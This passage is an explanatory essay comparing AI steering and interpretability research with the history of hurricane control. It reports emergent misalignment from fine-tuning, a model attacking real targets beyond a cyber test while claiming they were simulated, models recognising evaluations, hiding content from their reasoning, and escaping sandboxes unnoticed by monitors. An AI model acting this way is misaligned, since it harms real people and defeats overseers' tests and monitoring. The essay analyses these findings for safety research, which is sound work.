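| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three kinds) | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| One vector trained for both reading and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns which direction best separates the two groups of texts. It detected concepts about as well as any method but steered worse than almost all of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to pick the feature that best matched each concept, the reading score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

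Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give a statistical reason why the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. For example, suppose one activation rises with both the concept and the length of the text, while a second depends only on length. The best way to read the concept is to subtract the second from the first, which cancels the effect of length. But steering along that direction would also push down the second activation, which has nothing to do with the concept.

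More generally, let Δμ be the difference between the two averages, and let Σ describe how activations vary together within each group. Under a simple statistical model, the best direction for reading is Σ⁻¹Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models along a range of directions between Σ⁻¹Δμ and Δμ, choosing strengths so that each direction disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering lay closer to Δμ than the best direction for reading did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

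Researchers can narrow the gap between reading and steering by looking for directions that work for both. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later layers. Steering improved substantially, while median reading accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used an internal measurement to predict how steerable 24 families of concepts would be. In one model's middle layer, the measurement was zero for five kinds of factual knowledge, and steering had no effect on them, even though a more complex probe could read all five.

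*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen matched autoencoder features to topics using the tags that users had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The features they chose steered almost as well as LoRA, the weakest of the three kinds of fine-tuning in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Most of the improvement remained when they left out the step that checked a feature's effect on the model's output, so in this case better reading did lead to better steering. But they kept only the 50 best matches from each site and tuned the strength for each feature, so a typical feature may do much worse.

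Steering can work even when reading fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a steering vector made a Llama model give the first letter of a word with 96 percent accuracy, but applying the model's own output step to its intermediate activations revealed the answer only 5 percent of the time. A more powerful reading method closed the gap in five of ten such cases, so some of the failures came from the first reading method, not the network.

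### Correcting medical mistakes

The difference between reading and steering matters most when a model makes dangerous errors. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 descriptions of patients and asked which ones needed urgent help. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, caught only 65 of the 144 hazardous cases. Yet a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, scoring 0.982. The team then tried four ways of using a model's internals to correct its answers. They tested the first on a different model, Steerling-8B.

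| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model's built-in medical concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Strengthening sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting activations at a critical layer | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Adding a strong steering vector | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the medical concepts did no better than changing concepts at random. The strong steering vector helped, but three-quarters of the errors remained.

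The probe's score probably exaggerates how much information about hazards the model held. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and 132 of those were hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 were hazards. A probe that only distinguished the doctor's cases from the real messages would score about 0.83. The autoencoder also had a poor chance of success, because the team trained it on only these 400 cases. The gap between reading the model and correcting it is probably real here, but smaller than it looks.

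### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

A steering vector with a good average effect can still be unreliable. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most about a particular trait, such as a tendency to flatter users. They applied the vectors to two models at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how quickly the preference for the intended answer rose as the strength increased. If the preference fell instead, the vector was having the opposite of its intended effect.

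In several sets, this happened for almost half of the questions. An average can hide this problem. If 55 percent of answers move two points in the intended direction and 45 percent move one point in the opposite direction, the average is still a gain of 0.65 points. Some of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the intended answer was option A or B, even though the researchers had balanced these when they made the vectors.

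The effect of steering can also depend on how consistently a model gives the same answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. When a model was wrong and its answers varied between attempts, steering made it decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often. When it kept repeating the same wrong answer, the increase was only 2 to 5 points. Steering rarely produced the right answer, even for questions that the model sometimes got right.

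But developers can sometimes predict when steering will be unreliable. Tan and colleagues found that vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually worked with altered ones too, with a correlation of 0.89 in one model and 0.69 in the other. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 of these sets of questions and found that steering was more reliable when the example pairs used to make a vector differed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Developers can check both before they use a vector. Stormfury's crews had no such check, because nobody measured the supercooled water in Debbie's clouds before seeding them.

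### How insecure code changed a whole model

Fine-tuning is much more powerful than most steering vectors, but it can have unintended effects. Betley and colleagues discovered an example in 2025, by accident according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

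Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had a similar effect. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Training on good advice did not cause this. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a model by rewarding bad answers, without giving it examples to copy.

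The training worked on the narrow task but had unexpected effects elsewhere. The developers had a great deal of influence over the model but did not control it. Langmuir would have been in the same position with the Savannah hurricane if his dry ice had turned it.

To find an explanation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training and steered the model with each one. Steering the original model towards the ten features that stood out made it misbehave, and steering the misaligned models away from them reduced their misbehaviour. The most effective feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona".

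Some researchers think a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Training it on bad answers may strengthen the characters most likely to give such answers, along with their other habits.

Stories about villains are a plausible but incomplete explanation of the problem. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the relevant features to web pages about villains, domination and harmful agency. Training on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. The form of the training data evidently matters as well as its subject.

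*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls the reason for the broad effect contested. It also notes that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge marks the same answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* criticises the persona explanations for relying on a narrow set of tools and subjective definitions.

There is some evidence that developers could forecast part of the effect of narrow fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before this fine-tuning could predict differences in its alignment scores afterwards. Predicting these scores would be more useful for steering than predicting the loss, because they concern how the model behaves.

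### Corrections that began inside the network

A correction can work even when the explanation behind it is disputed. Wang and colleagues suppressed misalignment by steering models away from the toxic persona. Vetter and colleagues did much the same in four other models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models nearly back to its original level.

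Persona vectors, also developed in 2025, apply the difference between averages to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. To find a vector for "evil", for example, researchers instruct a model to be evil in some conversations and kind in others, then subtract one set of average activations from the other. Developers can monitor how far the model moves along the vector, or push in the opposite direction to suppress the trait. This could counteract unwanted changes from fine-tuning without more training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, despite its criticisms, describes evidence that narrow training shifts models along these vectors, which could account for their misbehaviour.

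These results look much better than the scores for autoencoder features in AxBench, probably in part because the researchers chose features differently. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues chose features whose labels matched a concept. Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 candidates and kept the ones that changed the behaviour they cared about. Broad traits may also be easier to steer than specific topics such as a bridge.

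The toxic persona feature also worked as an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the feature became more active with as little as 5 percent bad data, while the model still scored zero on their test for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. A developer who saw the warning could clean up the data instead of steering the network's activations.

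Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions. That standard seems fair, and the early warning meets it. Steering vectors are only one way to use what researchers find inside a network.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a fairly easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had a test that readily detected it. When they searched without that test, the toxic persona was still among the 100 features whose activity had risen most, so someone who examined all 100 might have spotted it. They do not know how well they could have identified which features caused the misbehaviour.

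### Why prompting and fine-tuning need so little understanding

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting did best in AxBench partly because developers train these models to follow instructions. A prompt uses abilities that training has already built, so a user can steer the model without understanding its internals.

An instruction can also have different effects in different places. If a user asks for a poem that mentions baseball, the model can bring baseball in where it fits, while a typical steering vector adds the same push at every word. With every steering method tested in AxBench, stronger pushes made models worse at following the original instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage", which makes it more useful for research than for products.

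Fine-tuning uses feedback to adjust a network's weights. As Pope pointed out, this works even if nobody knows how the network functions. But the feedback covers only the examples and scores that developers provide. In the insecure-code experiment, it didn't cover how the model should answer questions on other subjects.

The same method can repair the damage with little data. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice instead improved the model's general behaviour almost as much, leaving a score of 0.5 percent, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

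Prompting also had an advantage in AxBench because it is easy to ask a model to mention a topic and to check that it did. It is much harder to write an instruction against a fault that nobody has noticed, especially if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In such cases, methods that read the model's internals may be more useful than their steering scores suggest.

### Does the gap run the same way as in the weather?

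The closest parallel to the weather is a probe that reads a concept well but steers the network badly. Like a barometer, it can give useful information without being a good means of control. The medical experiment also fits this pattern, because the available interventions left most of the errors uncorrected.

Weather forecasts improved while the means of changing a hurricane stayed too weak to matter. Fine-tuning mostly has the opposite problem. Developers can change a model's behaviour dramatically with a few thousand examples, but they can't reliably predict what else will change.

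Better prediction could therefore help AI developers more than it would have helped Stormfury. With a perfect forecast of a seeded hurricane, the crews would probably have learned that silver iodide would not weaken it, but they had nothing stronger to drop. A developer who could predict that a set of training examples would make a model malicious could choose different examples.

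## Which differences between the weather and AI systems matter most?

AI developers build the systems they are trying to steer, whereas Stormfury seeded natural hurricanes. Developers can read and change every weight, make exact copies and repeat a test thousands of times. These abilities remove two of the main reasons that weather control failed, which were that researchers could act on a storm only weakly and had no untreated copy to compare it with. The most important disadvantage for AI developers is that a model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested.

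For now, being able to read every weight is the least useful of the advantages. Nobody can yet derive a full account of what a model will do from its weights, and in the steering experiments even a good reading of the model's internals often didn't show where to intervene.

### The untreated copy

Gentry had to compare Hurricane Debbie with other storms, but a developer who trains a model further still has the old version and can give both versions the same tasks. Any difference in behaviour comes from the extra training or from the random choices a model makes as it writes, and those random choices average out over many runs.

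Repetition also makes small effects measurable. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of runs before a change to its training and in 1 percent afterwards. Running each version about 2,300 times would give an 80 percent chance of a p-value below 0.05. Stormfury's crews would have needed more than 6,000 years to complete 4,600 trials at the rate they seeded hurricanes.

Repeated runs can show whether an AI system's misbehaviour was a fluke, as in the case of the Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked the model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against misuse for hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went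 beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 11 and 35 percent, which is too high for the incident to have been a fluke.

AISI's researchers could then recreate the situation, which nobody could do with Debbie. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model in simulated copies of the original test and also asked it what the test allowed. It frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. That counts against the simplest explanation, that the model could not tell real people from simulated ones. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was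 especially prominent in Mythos 5.

But repeating a test removes luck only from the result of that test. Running one scenario a thousand times shows very well how a model behaves in that scenario, but may reveal little about how it behaves in a different one.

Copying also has a drawback. Everyone who uses a given version of a model uses the same weights, so a fault the developers missed reaches all of them at once, just as a correction does.

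### Nicole Rust's question about the brain

The neuroscientist Nicole Rust has already tried carrying the weather story over to another system. In an essay for The Transmitter, Rust asks whether the brain is uncontrollable like the weather, and puts the question to 14 experts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists learned to forecast the weather but not to control it, because it is chaotic.
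2. The brain may be chaotic as well, or may sit close to the boundary between order and disorder.
3. Attempts to pull a brain out of a seizure, depression or psychosis might therefore fail in the way that attempts to control hurricanes did.

Rust treats the conclusion as a possibility to examine. Researchers may yet find well-aimed pushes that work, though finding them would take extremely precise models of the brain. The brain also seems able to restore itself, since most seizures end within minutes.

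The argument is weakest in its step about the weather. Chaos was rarely the first obstacle in the American programmes, so even if the brain turns out to be chaotic, treatments won't necessarily share Stormfury's fate. It would be more useful to ask whether doctors can intervene strongly and precisely enough.

One of the experts made a similar point. A physicist can move an ordinary magnet by simply applying a magnetic field. Even in a simple model of a neural network, the equivalent would be a complicated combination of inputs that excites some cells and inhibits others, and brain researchers don't have tools that can deliver one. The expert considered this a serious problem even without chaos.

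AI researchers do have such a tool in the steering vector, which can raise some activations and lower others. They can also reset the system to the same starting conditions and watch what it does, an experiment that Rust calls ideal but impossible. A second expert pointed out that no two brains are alike, so doctors may have to tailor each treatment to the patient. Researchers don't have to tailor an intervention to each copy of a model.

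### Changing the settings instead of pushing the state

The reply most relevant to AI concerned Lorenz's three equations. One way to act on that system is to push its state, the values of x, y and z at a given moment. The other is to change its parameters, the fixed numbers σ, r and b that govern how the state evolves. The expert called changing the parameters indirect "but much more powerful", because it can remove the chaos.

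The equations bear this out. The parameter r represents how strongly the fluid is heated from below, and at Lorenz's value of 28 the motion never settles. Suppose someone turns the heating down until r is 10. To find out where the fluid could come to a steady state, we set all three rates of change to zero:

- dx/dt = 0 gives y = x.
- dy/dt = 0 then gives z = r − 1 = 9, provided the fluid is turning at all.
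- dz/dt = 0 gives x² = b(r − 1) = 24, so x is about 4.9 or −4.9, depending on which way the fluid turns.

With r lowered to 10, the fluid ends up turning steadily in one direction or the other from almost any start, and small disturbances die away, so no further pushes are needed to keep it steady. Miyoshi and Sun's controller left r at 28, so it had to keep monitoring and pushing the state to hold it on one wing.

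A neural network has the same division, with activations as the state and weights as the parameters. A steering vector changes the activations only while the developer keeps adding it. Training changes the weights, which then affect every text the model processes. In *AxBench*, all three kinds of fine-tuning beat every steering vector, as we would expect from the Lorenz reply.

However, prompting did even better, and it relies on what earlier training built into the weights without changing them. So changing the weights is not always the best way to get a particular result, though gentler methods may depend on it.

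The same distinction applies to weather control. Cloud seeding pushed the state of the atmosphere. Spreading coloured matter on the ice, which von Neumann discussed, would have changed something closer to a parameter, the share of sunlight that the Earth absorbs. That change might have had enormous effects without letting anyone choose where it rained.

Changing the parameters gives a lot of power but little precision, and this is true of neural networks too. The expert who wrote about Lorenz's equations hoped only to restrict the range of paths that brain activity could take, not to control the activity itself. That would often be enough for AI, because developers don't need to choose every word a model writes if they can make harmful answers very unlikely.

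A change to a model's weights may also affect behavior that developers didn't mean to change. Another of Rust's experts warned that one molecule may belong to several of the loops that keep a brain working, so repairing one loop could destroy another. Similarly, fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it give malicious answers about other subjects. Lorenz's system has three parameters, and it takes only a little algebra to work out where a change in r will leave it. Developers of a large network, which has billions of parameters, usually have to make a change and then test for the consequences.

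In the same discussion, one expert observed that people who can't control the weather build houses and control the temperature inside. An AI developer can likewise control a model's surroundings by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach and do. A well-built sandbox can make a mistake in training less dangerous.

### Is chaos the right worry for AI?

A language model's output does have something in common with chaotic weather, because a different word early in an answer can change everything after it. Developers usually let a model pick each piece of text partly at random, so a model asked twice for the same computer program may write two quite different ones.

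Someone trying to steer a model rarely needs to predict its exact output. A user who asks for a program wants one that works and does no harm, and thousands of different programs would meet that standard. Developers can estimate how often the model produces an acceptable one by running it many times. Each new conversation also starts from the same weights, so a small difference in one conversation does not carry over into the next unless someone saves it.

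An agent that works for days is more worrying, because each step depends on the ones before. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance at each step of making a mistake that spoils the rest of the job. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. But this risk would accumulate even if small differences never grew, and the remedy is to check the work often enough to catch the mistakes.

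In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue nearly the opposite, that chaos would limit what a very powerful AI could do. They point out that weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, and that no amount of intelligence can recover information that chaos has destroyed. They think some important aspects of human behaviour may be unpredictable for the same reason. If so, even a superintelligence might struggle to control a person precisely over the long term.

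Heninger and Johnson are right about the limits of prediction, but manipulation needs much less than perfect prediction, and readers of the essay raised good objections. A skilled pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers without predicting its path far ahead. Con artists manipulate people with ordinary intelligence and no theory of the brain. One reader argued that a weak influence can steer a chaotic system, and another agreed, but only for as long as the influence continues. That matches the results of the control simulation experiments. Someone manipulated by an AI might then recover by staying away from it for a while, but chaos would not protect them while they were still talking to it.

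They also describe a complication that fits the steering problem better. The average behaviour of a chaotic system is often predictable even when its exact path is not. But some systems behave quite differently depending on how they start, so averages from one set of runs may not predict the averages from another. A neural network can have this problem without being chaotic. If it behaves differently outside tests, even very accurate test results will mislead its developers.

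### A model that recognises a test

The researchers who seeded clouds in Florida hid the random draw from the people who measured the rain, but not from the clouds, which can't infer anything about an experiment. AI systems can, and this is becoming a serious difficulty for developers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the same institute's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

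A model may consider the possibility without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as it would anywhere else. But the figure makes good test results harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports one very good result, from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

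A simple calculation shows how much of this fall test recognition could explain in principle. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and exactly as badly as Mythos 5 when it does not. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, its overall rate of violations would be

0.96 × 0% + 0.04 × 39% ≈ 1.6%

which is lower than the rate that Anthropic measured. On these assumptions, training could have achieved nothing outside tests and still produced an impressive result.

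The assumptions are extreme, and the two percentages come from different tests. There are also reasons to doubt that suspicion explains most of the fall. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, yet one of those models, Claude Opus 5.5, broke the rules almost exactly as rarely, in 3.3 percent of scenarios. If suspicion were the main reason for the fall, Opus 5.5 should have broken the rules noticeably more often, unless it had suspicions that it did not write down.

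Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated and attacked them. A developer who discards every bad result in which the model thought it was in a simulation would repeat the mistake Stormfury's scientists made when they explained away the days without a response. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. That seems right, especially since the people in the original incident were real.

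XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. The similar result for Opus 5.5 suggests that training explains a good part of the improvement, though nobody has a firm estimate of how much.

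Developers could get an estimate by looking only at runs in which the model shows no sign of suspicion. If it shows suspicion in 96 percent of runs, they would need about 2,500 runs to collect 100 of these, which is feasible. But those 100 would not be a random sample, because they might be unusual in other ways, such as having simpler tasks. Making tests harder to distinguish from real work would help more. So would measuring inside the network whether the model recognizes a test, as Leike's colleagues have done, because its written reasoning may not include everything that affects its answer.

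### Watching models at work

Developers can also watch what models do in real use, where there is no test to recognise. They often have a second AI model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent monitorable to the extent that this kind of review can catch it doing something undesirable. AISI tracked the properties that make agents monitorable and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected.

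One of those properties is that a model has to reason in writing to solve hard problems, and a monitor can read that writing. AISI's researchers measured difficulty by estimating how long a strong mathematics student would need for each problem. Without written working, earlier models could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It is not known how often they leave content out without being told.

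In another experiment, researchers asked models to try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by a pre-release Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of the runs. If it tried in all the others, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated series of actions.

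This result is consistent with the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent. Anthropic measured how often a model broke out of its bounds while doing some other task, and AISI measured how well it could do so when asked. A model can become less inclined to misbehave and also better at hiding misbehavior. Mills (2026) also observes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer but harder to monitor.

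Hurricanes were hard to measure in the 1960s, but they did not become harder, and better aircraft eventually revealed how little supercooled water the storms contained. Advances in AI, by contrast, can make the instruments used to study it less reliable. AISI still finds monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that this trend will reverse without intervention.

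This makes it harder to rely on the great advantage of AI developers, which is that they can correct their mistakes.

### Low risk, and the reason for it

Anthropic publishes its own estimates of how dangerous its models are. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the chance that misaligned models cause catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

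METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report and agreed that the risk was probably low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training.

The difference matters because some of the reasons will last longer than others. Roughly speaking, to cause a catastrophe a model has to attempt something harmful, be capable of it, and get past the safeguards. Suppose the chances of these are 10 percent, 1 percent and 50 percent, which multiply to a risk of 0.05 percent. If a later model has a 40 percent chance of being capable and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 2 percent, forty times as high. A developer who thought alignment training had kept the risk low would have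 no reason to expect this increase.

People made a similar mistake when they credited seeding with weakening Hurricane Debbie, since eyewall replacement can explain the weakening. Anyone who relied on silver iodide to weaken the next hurricane would have been disappointed. In both cases the good outcome is real, but being wrong about its cause leads people to be wrong about whether it will happen again.

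The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because its risk report doesn't attribute the low risk to training alone. The report first argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and only later discusses how they are inclined to behave. It also lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.

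METR's judgement also has limits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The process was considerably more open than in 1950, when the chairman of the Research and Development Board had a sceptical review of Langmuir's claims classified.

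Another difference, which favours the developers, is that AI models become more capable because people train them to be, whereas a hurricane that has replaced its eyewall may grow strong again whatever anyone does. If developers learn that weak capabilities are keeping the risk low, they can hold off on making stronger models until they have a better reason to think them safe.
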